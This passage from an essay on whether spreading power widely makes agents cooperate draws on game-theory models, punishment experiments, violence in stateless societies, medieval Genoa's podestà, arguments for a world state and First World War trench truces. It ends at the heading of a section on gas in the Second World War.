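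| 30 | A random side | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | Both defend |
| 30 | An undefended side | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | Both defend or neither does |

When the reservoir is worth 15, a random threat creates a prisoner's dilemma. An intelligent enemy creates a stag hunt instead, because leaving one's own side undefended then guarantees disaster. The players may be better off facing the intelligent enemy, even though it is more dangerous, and the enemy would do better by attacking at random. A government might also have reason not to tell its people that a threat is natural.

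When the reservoir is worth 30, the effect reverses. Both players defend it against a random threat whatever the other does, but against an intelligent enemy each defends it only if they trust the other to do the same. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, call this the sucker effect. Harsher conditions give people less reason to abandon a partner who is cooperating, but also less reason to cooperate alone. Which effect is stronger depends on the circumstances, so adversity does not always bring people together.

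Accidents are like the random threat, except that several can happen at once. Suppose a guard now costs 9.5 and an explosion costs each neighbour 100, as at first. If the other two bombs have guards, a third saves Dana 10, so she hires one. If one of them has no guard, hiring one saves her only 9, because the unguarded bomb may destroy her farm anyway. Everyone hiring a guard and nobody hiring one are therefore both equilibria. With 30 neighbours and no other guards, hers would save her less than 0.5. As more people acquire dangerous weapons, each may come to feel that being careful is pointless.

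Economists call this problem interdependent security, and companies face it too. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, give the example of the 2013 horse-meat scandal, in which one supplier's fraud hurt retailers that had sold its meat as beef. In their model, firms can inspect what their partners send them or share the cost of making every firm safe. If firms can't see one another's costs and precautions, they all have reason to join a shared scheme, partly because they learn more by joining. If this information is public, a firm may prefer to stay out and free-ride on the others' spending.

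### Deterrence among three or more

The dangers described so far did not depend on malice within the group. When members might attack one another, the presence of a third party changes the calculation, because killing one member no longer makes the killer safe.

*Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises a 1997 article by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams on three-way duels, or truels. Suppose Dana, Piet and Olga are perfect shots with unlimited bullets, take turns in that order, and may fire into the air. If Dana kills either opponent, the other will shoot her next for their own safety, even if they didn't care about the victim. Each player faces the same threat, so all three fire into the air, and adding a third shooter makes everyone safer in this case.

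This peace depends on there always being another turn. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assume that each player wants above all to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, all three holding fire is never an equilibrium. With more than one round, exactly one player survives if they take turns, and nobody survives if they shoot simultaneously. In the simultaneous game, an agreement to hold fire can save all three, but only if someone can enforce it. Kilgour and Brams likewise found that pacts were fragile, but that an indefinite number of rounds discouraged shooting because nobody could plan to fire last.

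Being the best shot can also be a disadvantage. Suppose Olga hits her target 80% of the time, Piet 60% and Dana 40%. Chance decides who shoots next, nobody may fire into the air, and everyone aims at the more accurate opponent. Piet and Dana both aim at Olga, and Olga aims at Piet, so Olga is the first to die with probability (0.6 + 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4), or 56%. By the time anyone aims at Dana, only one opponent is left. Her chance of being the last survivor is 37%, compared with 33% for Piet and 30% for Olga.

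According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, this is the usual pattern in earlier research, unless the players differ dramatically in skill. The pattern supports Cannon's expectation that others will band together against an exceptionally strong agent, and it gives agents a reason not to become one. But it doesn't make anyone peaceful, since two of the three players still die.

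### Not knowing who attacked

Everyone in a truel can see who fired, but the victim of a cyberattack, or perhaps of an engineered germ, may not know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who wants to retaliate only against the guilty attacker but receives unreliable evidence about which of several possible attackers that is.

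Suppose one of Olga's two neighbours, Dana or Piet, poisons her cattle at night. The evidence points to the guilty neighbour 70% of the time and to the innocent one 30%, and Olga retaliates only if she is more than 50% sure. If Dana and Piet are equally likely culprits, evidence against Dana makes Olga 70% sure that Dana did it, so Olga retaliates. If Piet is instead four times as likely as Dana to attack, the same evidence makes Olga only 37% sure that Dana is guilty, so Dana can attack without fear of punishment.

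One aggressive neighbour thus gives the others cover, and Baliga and colleagues found that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do. This is a particular danger of decentralised power, because one reckless agent can weaken deterrence against many other armed agents, even if they have no quarrel with one another and no wish to imitate it.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warn that if the United States answered every cyberattack by hitting China or Russia, it might punish the wrong country, and other adversaries would be tempted to attack. Waiting for near-certainty, however, lets too many attackers escape. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks in the Titan Rain intrusions. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves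 Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of retaliation to the difficulty of identifying the attackers.

Even a victim who knows who attacked needs a target for retaliation. In *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, Brams and Kilgour (2007) argue that the superpowers strengthened deterrence during the Cold War by making sure they could strike back. Terrorists are much harder to deter because they are difficult to find and have few targets worth damaging. A small group with a terrible weapon could therefore make everyone else more vulnerable without becoming equally vulnerable.

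## Equal and unequal power to reward and punish

The second reading of the claim is that stronger agents in a population cooperate more than weaker ones. Experimenters can test this by letting people fine one another and varying how much each fine takes from its target. The simplest experiments give everyone in a group equal power.

### When everyone can punish harder

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, put 120 people into groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, every player got 20 units and chose how many to put into a common project. Each contributed unit paid 0.4 to every member, so the group earned 1.6 but the contributor ended up 0.6 worse off. In most versions, the players then saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce anyone's income. Each unit spent on punishment cut the target's income by one,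 two, three or four units, depending on the version.

| Units destroyed per unit spent | Average contribution, out of 20 | Total spent on punishment | Total destroyed | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 300 | 300 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 512 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 202 | 606 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 102 | 408 | 28.1 |

Contributions rose with every increase in the power to punish. In the last two rounds, 79% of the players who couldn't punish gave nothing, while 75% of those with the strongest punishments gave everything. Players spent only a third as much on the strongest punishments as on the weakest, but destroyed more income with them. They still ended up richer, because the threat of punishment made people contribute. The weakest punishments didn't raise earnings, and the increase was significant only when each unit spent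 on punishment destroyed at least three units of income.

A much larger experiment suggests that this result depends on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people, varying 14 features of the game at once. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes fully. Depending on the conditions, punishment raised efficiency by as much as 43% or cut it by as much as 44%.

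The amount of damage a punishment did relative to its cost was the least useful feature for predicting these effects. Whether players could talk to one another was the most useful, by a factor of three. One possible reason these results differ from the earlier ones is that these groups already contributed 73% without punishment, compared with 23% in Nikiforakis and Normann's groups, so stronger punishment had less room to raise contributions.

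### When victims can hit back

Nikiforakis and Normann's players never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, let players see who had punished them and retaliate. In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 3.5 units out of 20 without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and retaliation. In a smaller comparison where players could punish but not retaliate, contributions averaged 14.8. By the last round, contributions in the groups with retaliation had fallen to 2.7.

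Players retaliated against 30% of the punishments, usually at least as harshly as they had been punished. The threat of retaliation also made cooperators less willing to punish free-riders. Only 30% of the free-riders they did punish then gave more, compared with 89% in an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter that ruled out retaliation. In one group, three players gave everything for most of the game, but the fourth never gave more than 13 units, and the others eventually cut their contributions. In six of the ten rounds, groups earned less than they had without any punishment.

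Retaliation doesn't always lower cooperation. Andrighetto et al. compared their results with earlier ones and found no sign that it did. People who could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not they could retaliate.

Even when punishment increases cooperation, the punisher may not benefit. In *Winners don't punish*, a 2008 experiment by Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also choose costly punishment. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings. According to Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the five highest earners among the 104 students never used costly punishment.

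*When Punishment Pays* objects that these players had to choose between punishing and cooperating, whereas players in most experiments can do both. Pairs also have little need for a separate punishment, because if Piet cheats Dana, she can stop cooperating with him. In a larger group, if she stops contributing to a project that they share with Olga, she hurts Olga as well. Fines are more useful there because they can target the cheat.

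### Handing over the power to punish

Someone still has to pay to impose the fines and risk revenge. In one experiment, 350 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player started with a punishment power of 1, meaning that each unit they spent on punishment destroyed one unit of the victim's income. In some groups, players could pass the job of punishing to other members by giving them any part of their power before each round. If Dana gave all of hers to Piet, his punishments would do twice as much damage and hers would do none.

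Cooperation declined steadily when everyone kept a power of 1, but it persisted and even rose slightly when players could transfer power. Cooperators who didn't want to punish gave their power to cooperators who did, and free-riders began to contribute more as soon as a powerful member emerged, before being fined.

A third set of groups had the same transfers of power as the second set, but the players had no say in them. Cooperation declined there too, so concentrating power wasn't enough. The players also had to choose who held it, and choose well. Cooperation rose in 17 of the 27 groups that could choose. The other ten gave away about as much power for most of the experiment, but were less successful at getting it to someone who reliably punished free-riders.

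This result poses a problem for Cannon's view that spreading power widely makes agents cooperate, since cooperation failed here when power was equal and succeeded when it was unequal. But the players could take their power back in any round, so the strongest member depended on the others' consent. Powerful members also earned less than the group average, because they paid to punish others. Neither condition would hold for a singleton or for a neighbour who built his own bomb.

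### When one partner can punish harder

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested inequality that nobody had agreed to. In the experiment, 120 people played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 50 rounds. After each round, players could pay one unit to punish their partner, who lost one unit if the punisher was weak and four if the punisher was strong. Everyone played one game with an equal partner and one with an unequal partner. The table shows how often they cooperated.

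| | Weak partner | Strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak player** | 70% | 77% |
| **Strong player** | 78% | 84% |

In the experiment, two strong players cooperated more than two weak ones, which supports the idea that people cooperate more when everyone's power rises. But when a strong player met a weak one, the strong player was hardly more cooperative, cooperating 78% of the time compared with 77% for the weak player. Bone and colleagues also describe an earlier group experiment with unequal punishments, in which strong players contributed about as much as weak ones but punished more and earned more.

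The table excludes rounds that either player skipped. Weak players skipped 19% of rounds against strong partners, while strong players skipped only 4% against weak ones. Some of the apparent harmony in unequal pairs may therefore come from weak players choosing not to play.

Being punished did not make players cooperate. When a strong player cheated a strong partner who had cooperated, the cheater cooperated in the next round 71% of the time if the partner did not punish, but 22% of the time if the partner did. The threat of punishment could have caused the higher cooperation among strong pairs, since an effective threat prevents the cheating that would be punished, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

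### When the weaker partner has less to offer

Power can also mean being able to help. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models two partners who can each give up a payoff of c to help the other. Help between equals is worth b. If one partner is stronger, its help is worth (1 + α)b and the weaker partner's is worth (1 − α)b, where α, between 0 and 1, measures the asymmetry. When both help, the total benefit is the same as between equals, but the stronger partner gives more than it gets.

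Suppose Piet has a tractor and Dana has a spade. Helping costs each of them 0.4, b is 1 and α is 0.5, so his help is worth 1.5 to her and hers is worth 0.5 to him. Dana plays tit-for-tat, which means that she helps at first and then copies Piet's last move. If he always helps, he gains 0.1 a round. If he never does, he gains 0.5 once and then nothing. With w as the chance of another round, helping is better for him if 0.1/(1 − w) is more than 0.5, or if w is above 0.8. In general, cooperation can last only if

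w > c/((1 − α)b).

With equal tools, w would only need to be 0.4. If α were 0.6 or more, cooperation could not last however often they met, because Dana's help would be worth no more to Piet than what he gave up to help her.

The stronger partner in this model therefore has more reason to cheat. Colnaghi and colleagues cite supporting experiments in which people with less to gain from cooperation defect more often. This result fits Cannon's distrust of agents that can do without others, but it concerns the power to help. Unequal power to harm can have a different effect, as when peace was easier to keep because Piet had thirty weapons and Dana had ten.

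Colnaghi and colleagues also asked whether treating people according to their power is a good strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it hardly ever is. The most successful strategy is to cooperate with everyone when conditions favour cooperation and with no one when they don't.

It can be worthwhile in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk–dove. Suppose snow blocks the road between the two farms. Clearing it takes effort worth 0.8 in total, and the open road is worth 1.5 to Dana and 0.5 to Piet. If they share the work, she gains 1.1 and he gains 0.1. If she clears it alone, she still gains 0.7 and he gains 0.5. Piet does better by leaving the work to her unless they are likely to meet many more times. The successful strategy in such conditions is to cooperate with equals and stronger partners but exploit weaker ones.

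Agents in this model swap between strong and weak positions, so an exploited agent can expect to exploit others later. Even so, average cooperation falls in both games as asymmetry grows.

### Avoiding bullies

Dana might do better to find another partner. In *Avoiding the bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues simulated 20 agents who play hawk–dove and learn from experience. In each meeting, one agent visits another, and they can avoid a fight if everyone follows a convention such as "the host gives way". When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0.4, while two doves get 0.6 each. If two hawks fight, the higher-ranked one gets f and the other gets the lowest payoff.

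Once f reaches 0.4, the top agent loses nothing by fighting rather than giving way, and it starts to attack both at home and on visits. If agents meet at random, more of them do the same as f rises, until the convention collapses at about 0.7. The top half then always attack and the bottom half always give way.

If agents can choose whom to visit, most of them keep to the convention however large f is. They learn to stay away from bullies, and at most about a fifth of the population always attacks. The weakest agents earn the most, because everyone wants to visit them.

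Foley and colleagues then let rank depend on past earnings, which produced cycles. A high-ranking agent starts bullying, loses its visitors, earns less and drops in rank. It learns to give way again, becomes popular, rises and goes back to bullying. Over time the agents all earn about the same. In their example with f at 0.6, about 11% of meetings end in fights, compared with 31% when ranks are fixed and agents meet at random.

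This result is encouraging because the weak need neither an alliance nor a way to talk to each other. But it depends on bullies being fairly harmless. An agent that gives way still gets 0.4, so even meeting a bully is better than meeting nobody. Bullies also can't stop the others from meeting, and they need visitors to stay rich. Avoidance would do little to restrain an agent that could kill its hosts or produce everything it needed alone.

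### Treating the weak well as insurance

Even a powerful agent may have a selfish reason to treat the weak well. The argument comes from speculation about AI systems and civilisations in space. However strong an agent is, it may one day meet a stronger one. If the strong spare only those who have spared the weak, each agent can protect itself by sparing weaker ones.

This insurance is worth buying only if

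p × v × r × L > the cost of treating the weak well.

Here p is the chance of meeting a stronger agent, and L is the loss if that agent attacks. A good record must also be visible, so v is how much more likely the stronger agent is to see a good record if the weaker one has behaved well than if it has not. The chance that the stronger agent follows the rule is r.

Suppose Piet would gain 1 by taking Dana's field and lose 100 if a stronger neighbour attacked him. If p is 10% and v and r are both 50%, sparing Dana is worth 2.5 to him in expected protection, so he should leave her field alone. If p is only 1%, sparing her is worth only 0.25, so he should take the field.

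If everyone knows who the strongest agent is, cooperation can break down. Suppose Olga is the strongest agent there will ever be. She has no one to fear, so she has no selfish reason to follow the rule. Piet then can't protect himself from her by sparing Dana, so he has no reason to follow it either. This resembles the repeated game with a known last round.

Supporters reply that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a newcomer can't be confident that nobody stronger exists. One critic compares the strong to lions warned about dragons. Lions that doubt the warning because they see no dragons will keep eating gazelles and have more cubs than the lions that hold back. The sceptical lions could therefore take over long before any dragon appeared, even if dragons were real.

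In the snowdrift model, a quarter of an agent's meetings are with a stronger partner, but that partner doesn't know how the agent has treated anyone else, so exploiting the weak can be the best strategy. Supporters of the rule argue that agents could work it out by reasoning alone, without ever having met. But a stronger agent still wouldn't know whether Piet had followed it, especially if he had left no witnesses or could fake his record. Supporters accept that the scheme would need good ways to investigate and prove past conduct.

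The insurance is also worthless if the stronger agent attacks everyone or spares everyone, because Piet's record then makes no difference. Some agents that follow the rule might still lose out to rivals that grow faster by seizing whatever they can. One supporter suggests that kind agents could avoid this by protecting weak civilisations in small areas and devoting everything else to growth. The insurance would then require few resources, but the weak could count on little more than survival.

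## Stateless societies in which anyone can kill anyone

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes began with much the same premise as Cannon and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by stealth or with the help of others. Equals have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they compete for it. Since anybody might attack, attacking first is often safest, and even people who only want to be left alone have to consider it. Hobbes called the result a war of every man against every man, by which he meant a constant readiness to fight, not constant fighting. He thought it would end only when everyone submitted to a sovereign strong enough to keep them all in awe.

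We can test his argument against real stateless societies in which nearly every man owned a lethal weapon. The test is imperfect because nobody in these societies could destroy the whole community, and a frightened family could usually move away.

### From weapons to restrained leaders

Among chimpanzees, a strong male with good allies gets more than his share of food and mates, and the others can do little about it. *Zoon politikon* (Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm, 2019) cites cases where three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him. Even a sleeping chimpanzee usually wakes up and fights back.

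A man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man from behind a bush. The anthropologist James Woodburn, whom Gintis and colleagues quote, thought this explained why many hunter-gatherers have no bosses. Every man, however weak or cowardly, had "the means to kill secretly anyone perceived as a threat", so it was dangerous to be conspicuously rich or powerful.

Weapons also make it easier for a group to act together against a bully. Christopher Boehm calls the result a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the rank and file dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They gossip about him, then warn him and then shun him. If he goes on threatening or killing people, they choose someone to kill him. They usually choose one of his close relatives, presumably because this makes revenge less likely. Would-be leaders therefore have to persuade people and be generous. Boehm found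 150 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers who stored little wealth. He saw this pattern in the 65 societies he has analysed so far.

Hobbes also started from the premise that anyone can kill anyone, but he predicted a much worse outcome. Fear may not fully explain the difference, because these hunters also relied on one another for meat when they were ill, injured or unlucky. Gintis and colleagues attribute equality to this dependence combined with the ability to punish, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

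Weapons did not guarantee equality either. When people began to store food and accumulate property, mostly within the past 10,000 years, some could pay for allies and guards, and hierarchy returned in many places even though weapons were as deadly as before. As with Olga's shelter, it mattered whether the powerful could protect themselves. Gintis and colleagues see the same pattern in modern politics, arguing that democracy spread when states came to depend on ordinary foot soldiers with rifles. They worry that robots could replace those soldiers.

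Modern hunter-gatherers may also be a poor guide to ancient ones. Thomson and colleagues cite Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, who point out that farmers have pushed many of today's foragers onto marginal land. Before farming, more groups may have been settled and unequal than anthropologists used to think.

### How often people killed each other

Restraining the powerful did not always make life safe. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Richard Lee lived with the !Kung, or Ju|'hoansi, of the Kalahari Desert, whom an earlier book had called "the harmless people". When he asked about old quarrels, people reluctantly told him about 22 killings between 1920 and 1955 (Lee 2003, *Hobbes, Rousseau, and the Ju|’hoansi*). All 25 killers were men, and so were 19 of the victims. Two of the three women who died were bystanders.

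The !Kung knew how dangerous their weapons were. Someone shot with a poisoned arrow had about an even chance of surviving, so when a quarrel began, others tried to keep men between 20 and 50 apart, since they had the arrows. Angry families often moved away for a few weeks. Former enemies arranged marriages between their groups. On four occasions the community agreed to put a killer to death. One of these men, |Twi, had killed three people. The men shot him with arrows until he "looked like a porcupine", and after he died the women stabbed his body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility.

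Our World in Data's *Data review* collects estimates of violent deaths, from war as well as murder, in many societies.

| Society | Way of life | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goilala, New Guinea | Small-scale farming | 550 |
| Murngin, Australia | Hunting and gathering | 330 |
| Tiwi, Australia, 1893–1903 | Hunting and gathering | 160 |
| !Kung, Kalahari | Hunting and gathering | 42 or 29 |
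| Andamanese, Indian Ocean | Hunting and gathering | 20 |
| Central Mexico, 1419–1519 | State | 250 |
| Germany, 1900–1990 | State | 160 |

The four hunter-gatherer groups all had lethal weapons, but their rates differ by a factor of more than 16, so something besides the power to kill must explain most of the difference.

The figures are also fragile. The Goilala rate comes from 29 deaths over 35 years among roughly 150 people, and would be half as high if the population had been 300. Our World in Data gives the !Kung rate as 42 per 100,000 a year before they came under state authority and 29 afterwards, but both numbers fit the same 22 killings in a population of about 1,500. Averaged over the 35 years in which the killings happened, the rate is 42, and over 50 years it is 29. The lower figure therefore seems to be an average that includes a peaceful period after 1955, not the rate under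 the state. Nine of the 22 deaths came from a single series of revenge killings, and without them the higher rate would be 25.

The homicide rate also depends on which deaths researchers count. In a mailing-list post, Mason (1996) pointed out that another researcher had found six infanticides in 500 !Kung births. At a birth rate of 40 per 1,000 people a year, that would add 48 deaths per 100,000 people a year, more than the rate for all the killings Lee counted. Infants cannot retaliate, so they did not share whatever protection the arrows gave adults.

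Lee (2019), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, describes the !Kung homicide rate as similar to the rates in troubled American cities such as Detroit. But he objects to Steven Pinker's use of other societies to argue that life before the state was generally very violent. Of the 27 stateless societies in one of Pinker's tables, 12 farmed in or near New Guinea, and only five were even roughly comparable to ancient nomadic foragers. Lee prefers a survey by Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli, who examined reports on 2,930 skeletons from 400 sites older than 8000 BCE. They found clear signs of violence at only a handful of sites, though at one, Jebel Sahaba on the Nile, 24 of 58 people seem to have died violently.

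This is good evidence that mass killing was uncommon at those sites, but weaker evidence about murder, because a poisoned arrow in the stomach leaves no mark on bone. Gintis and colleagues read the wider evidence differently and think it thoroughly refutes the idea of a peaceful past. They add that rules against killing were weaker between bands than within them, so weapons made neighbouring bands very dangerous to each other.

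Lee concludes that the !Kung fit neither Hobbes's picture nor the opposite one of natural harmony. They let no one rule over them and usually stopped quarrels from becoming deadly, but when a man did kill, they had no reliable way to prevent the next killing. After 1948 they could take disputes to a headman of the neighbouring Tswana, whose court was very popular because it let them settle serious conflicts without the threat of retaliation. But even with courts and police, the rate of violent death rose fourfold in the 1970s, as cash and alcohol became common.

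### Keeping order by feud

Fear of revenge can keep order. In *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard (1940) described a cattle-herding people who had no government but were not constantly at war with one another. In *The preservation of order in stateless societies*, the political scientist Bates (1983) explained this with game theory. He argued that cattle raiding would be a prisoner's dilemma if thieves did not have to fear revenge from the victim's relatives.

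Suppose Piet's family could steal eight cows from Dana's. If there is a 50% chance that her relatives will take revenge, and his family would then lose the equivalent of 20 cows, the theft loses them two cows on average. If a theft or killing does happen, the offender's family can offer cattle as compensation, which lets both sides avoid a feud without looking weak. Marriages between families also discourage raids, because some of a raider's own relatives may live with the victims.

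The weakness of this system is that people have to carry out the threat often enough for others to believe it. Among the !Kung, 15 of the 22 killings were part of feuds. Revenge may have deterred some future killers, but each revenge killing also gave someone a new death to avenge.

Wealth makes the problem worse. Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, model two groups that divide their time between work, military training and leisure. If they meet only once, they can both stay unarmed only if

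extra output from an hour's work ≥ the other group's output × the extra share that an hour's training would let them seize.

Suppose an hour's work produces one more sack of grain, and an hour's training would enable a group to seize 2% of an unarmed neighbour's harvest. If the neighbour's harvest is 50 sacks or less, a group gains nothing by training instead of working. If it is 200, an hour's training brings in four sacks, so both groups arm. The prospect of a long feud allows groups to grow richer before they arm, but for any given level of patience there is still a limit.

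Groups in this position can keep the peace by working less, so that they are not worth robbing. Or they can arm themselves, which takes time but may let them work more and still end up richer. Bates and colleagues write that "poverty can be the price of peace", and they see this trade-off in colonial Kenya, where coffee and the growth of Nairobi made Kikuyu land more valuable. Kikuyu families first fought over the land in court, and some later killed for it during the Mau Mau rebellion.

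People who live with this trade-off sometimes try to escape it. The Plateau Tonga of what is now Zambia supported the movement against British rule, but they wanted to take over the colonial government rather than abolish it. They remembered having to defend their own lives and property and feared having to do so again.

### The clans of Genoa

*Building a State*, a chapter by the economic historian Avner Greif, gives a much more detailed example from medieval Genoa of both the trade-off and an attempt to escape it. Shortly after 1096, the Genoese formed a self-governing commune with elected consuls and no ruler. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the ships and soldiers that mattered most. The city lived by piracy and by trading under privileges such as lower customs duties, which foreign rulers granted to cities whose fleets they feared or needed. The clans had to combine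 their forces to win many of these privileges.

In Greif's model, either clan may attack the other and try to seize the city. The winner gets all future income from privileges but loses the profits of joint piracy. Peace lasts as long as both clans are well enough armed to make an attack unprofitable. Each new privilege makes the city more valuable to seize. It also rules out raids on whoever granted it, so an attacker has less to lose from ending joint piracy. Both clans therefore need more arms to deter an attack. Suppose a new privilege would earn each clan 10 a year but force each to spend another 12 on soldiers and towers. Both would refuse it, even though it would bring in 20 a year between them.

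Genoa's history fits this account. The clans kept the peace from 1099 to 1154, but by 1143 they were investing heavily in fortifications against each other. They worked together to gain privileges in the early 1100s and then stopped for about half a century. By 1154 Genoa apparently had no privileges in Egypt, Byzantium or North Africa, whereas nearby Pisa had them in all three. Pisa's trade grew faster even though it had at most 60% of Genoa's population. A single clan dominated Pisa and could expand trade without worrying about a rival.

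In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy with a large army. Because he threatened the city, each clan had less to gain by seizing it. The clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years and won privileges around the Mediterranean. Within a decade, overseas trade peaked at 14 times its 1155 level.

The threat receded in 1164, but the new wealth remained, so controlling the city was now worth much more. Civil war broke out that year and lasted until 1169, and the clans fought again from 1189 to 1194. They might have tried to avoid war by giving the more dissatisfied side a larger share of the income, but that side could have spent the money on soldiers and become still more dangerous.

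Another emperor, Henry VI, then demanded Genoese ships for an invasion of Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part under the old system, and the emperor's agent proposed that an outsider govern the city. This official, the podestà, served as military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. When the first podestà died, the Genoese chose his successor without asking Henry, and kept the office after defying him.

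Greif argues that the podestà could keep the peace because he was weak. Suppose each clan has 100 soldiers and the podestà has 30. He can't make himself dictator, since either clan could defeat him. Bribing him is also difficult, because a clan that won the city with his help could then refuse to pay him. But if he always joins a victim that fights back, any attacker faces 130 soldiers. The Genoese added rules to keep him neutral. He and his close relatives could not marry, trade or buy property in the city, and he had to stay for 15 days after his term while auditors examined his conduct.

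The clans got better results from a third party than from punishing each other directly, as did the players who lent their punishment power to a trusted member. No podestà ever tried to seize power, and trade grew by at least 6% a year from 1191 to 1214, twice the earlier rate. By 1314 it was more than 46 times as large as in 1160.

The system lasted for almost 150 years, but it left the clans armed and hostile. Feuds made going to public churches so dangerous that clans asked the pope for permission to build private ones. Other families grew rich and formed their own armed factions, which made it harder for a small force to decide the outcome of a conflict. After 1339 the system no longer kept the peace, and Genoa suffered 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries.

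Greif's explanation accounts for the timing of these events unusually well, though it rests largely on one city and one comparison. Other historians have thought the podestà was just a professional administrator and the profits of cooperation kept the peace. Greif replies that those profits had not been enough to save the consuls. If he is right, mutual deterrence gave Genoa enough cooperation for 55 years, but the clans had to pass up a great deal of trade to maintain it.

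### Does danger create common institutions?

Hobbes did not think that states needed a sovereign above them. He admitted that rulers were always armed against one another, but they protected their subjects' work, so anarchy among states caused less misery than anarchy among individuals. Immanuel Kant was more hopeful about institutions between states. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he argued that war and the burden of preparing for it would eventually drive states into a federation, even without goodwill. He later wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent.

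In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that whether anarchy is tolerable depends on violence interdependence, his term for how easily people can do each other serious violent harm. He thinks security requires avoiding both anarchy and rule from above, and that technology has enlarged the area within which people need to avoid both. Peoples separated by an ocean could once safely ignore each other, but nuclear missiles have made the whole world one such area. He therefore wants a world government based on mutual restraint, not a world sovereign. One of his models is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the federal government had no monopoly on legitimate force. That arrangement, like Genoa's, ended in civil war.

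In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that individuals and groups struggle for recognition as equals, and that any international system which denies some of them this recognition will be unstable. He also argues that anarchy encourages states to develop ever more destructive weapons, which makes the struggle harder to bear. In his view, these pressures will push the world through a series of stages towards a single state with a monopoly on organised violence. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objects to the word "inevitable" because people remain free to choose otherwise.

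Societies do not always adopt the institutions they need. The Genoese fought an intermittent civil war for 30 years before they adopted the podestà, and even then an emperor had to press them into it. If the clans had possessed weapons that could kill everyone in the city, they might not have survived long enough to adopt it. States also lack two of Genoa's advantages, since no threat from outside the world unites them and they have no neutral foreigner to hire.

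A world state might also become a tyranny. If it were strong enough to disarm every country, it would be the singleton that Cannon treats as the alternative to decentralised power, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Kant feared that a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism". The Genoese avoided a dictator by keeping their magistrate weak, but this worked only because the clans kept their weapons, which they eventually used to fight a destructive civil war.

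## War and restraint between states that can devastate each other

States cannot hire a podestà, so their restraint toward one another must have another explanation. Most of the evidence comes from the nuclear age, but in both world wars, enemies who were already fighting did not use all their power to harm each other.

### Truces in the trenches

On quiet stretches of the Western Front between 1914 and 1918, soldiers on opposite sides often avoided killing each other. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed these truces from diaries, letters and unit histories in *Trench Warfare, 1914–1918* (1980). The political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) as an example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so each could respond in kind to attacks or restraint. A side that fired one rifle grenade might get three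 back. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour every day, so the enemy knew when to keep away. Marksmen fired repeatedly at one point on a wall to show what they could do if the truce ended.

Generals found these truces hard to stop, because soldiers could use up plenty of ammunition and miss on purpose. They could not fake a raid in the same way, since a party that crossed to the enemy trench had to come back with prisoners or with casualties of its own. Each raid brought reprisals, and neither side could predict any longer what the other would do. In Axelrod's account, the raids that headquarters ordered destroyed the truces.

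The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the soldiers were never in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who raised his head to shoot risked his life and gained almost nothing, so he was better off not shooting, whatever the enemy did. If so, the truces were closer to what Keohane calls harmony. Gelman is probably right about many riflemen, but fear of reprisals still mattered for grenades and artillery, which soldiers could use from cover. In either case, the soldiers who kept the truces would have died without them, but the generals who ended them were miles behind the line. Mutual vulnerability is a much weaker restraint when the people making the decisions would not suffer the consequences.

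### Gas in the Second World War

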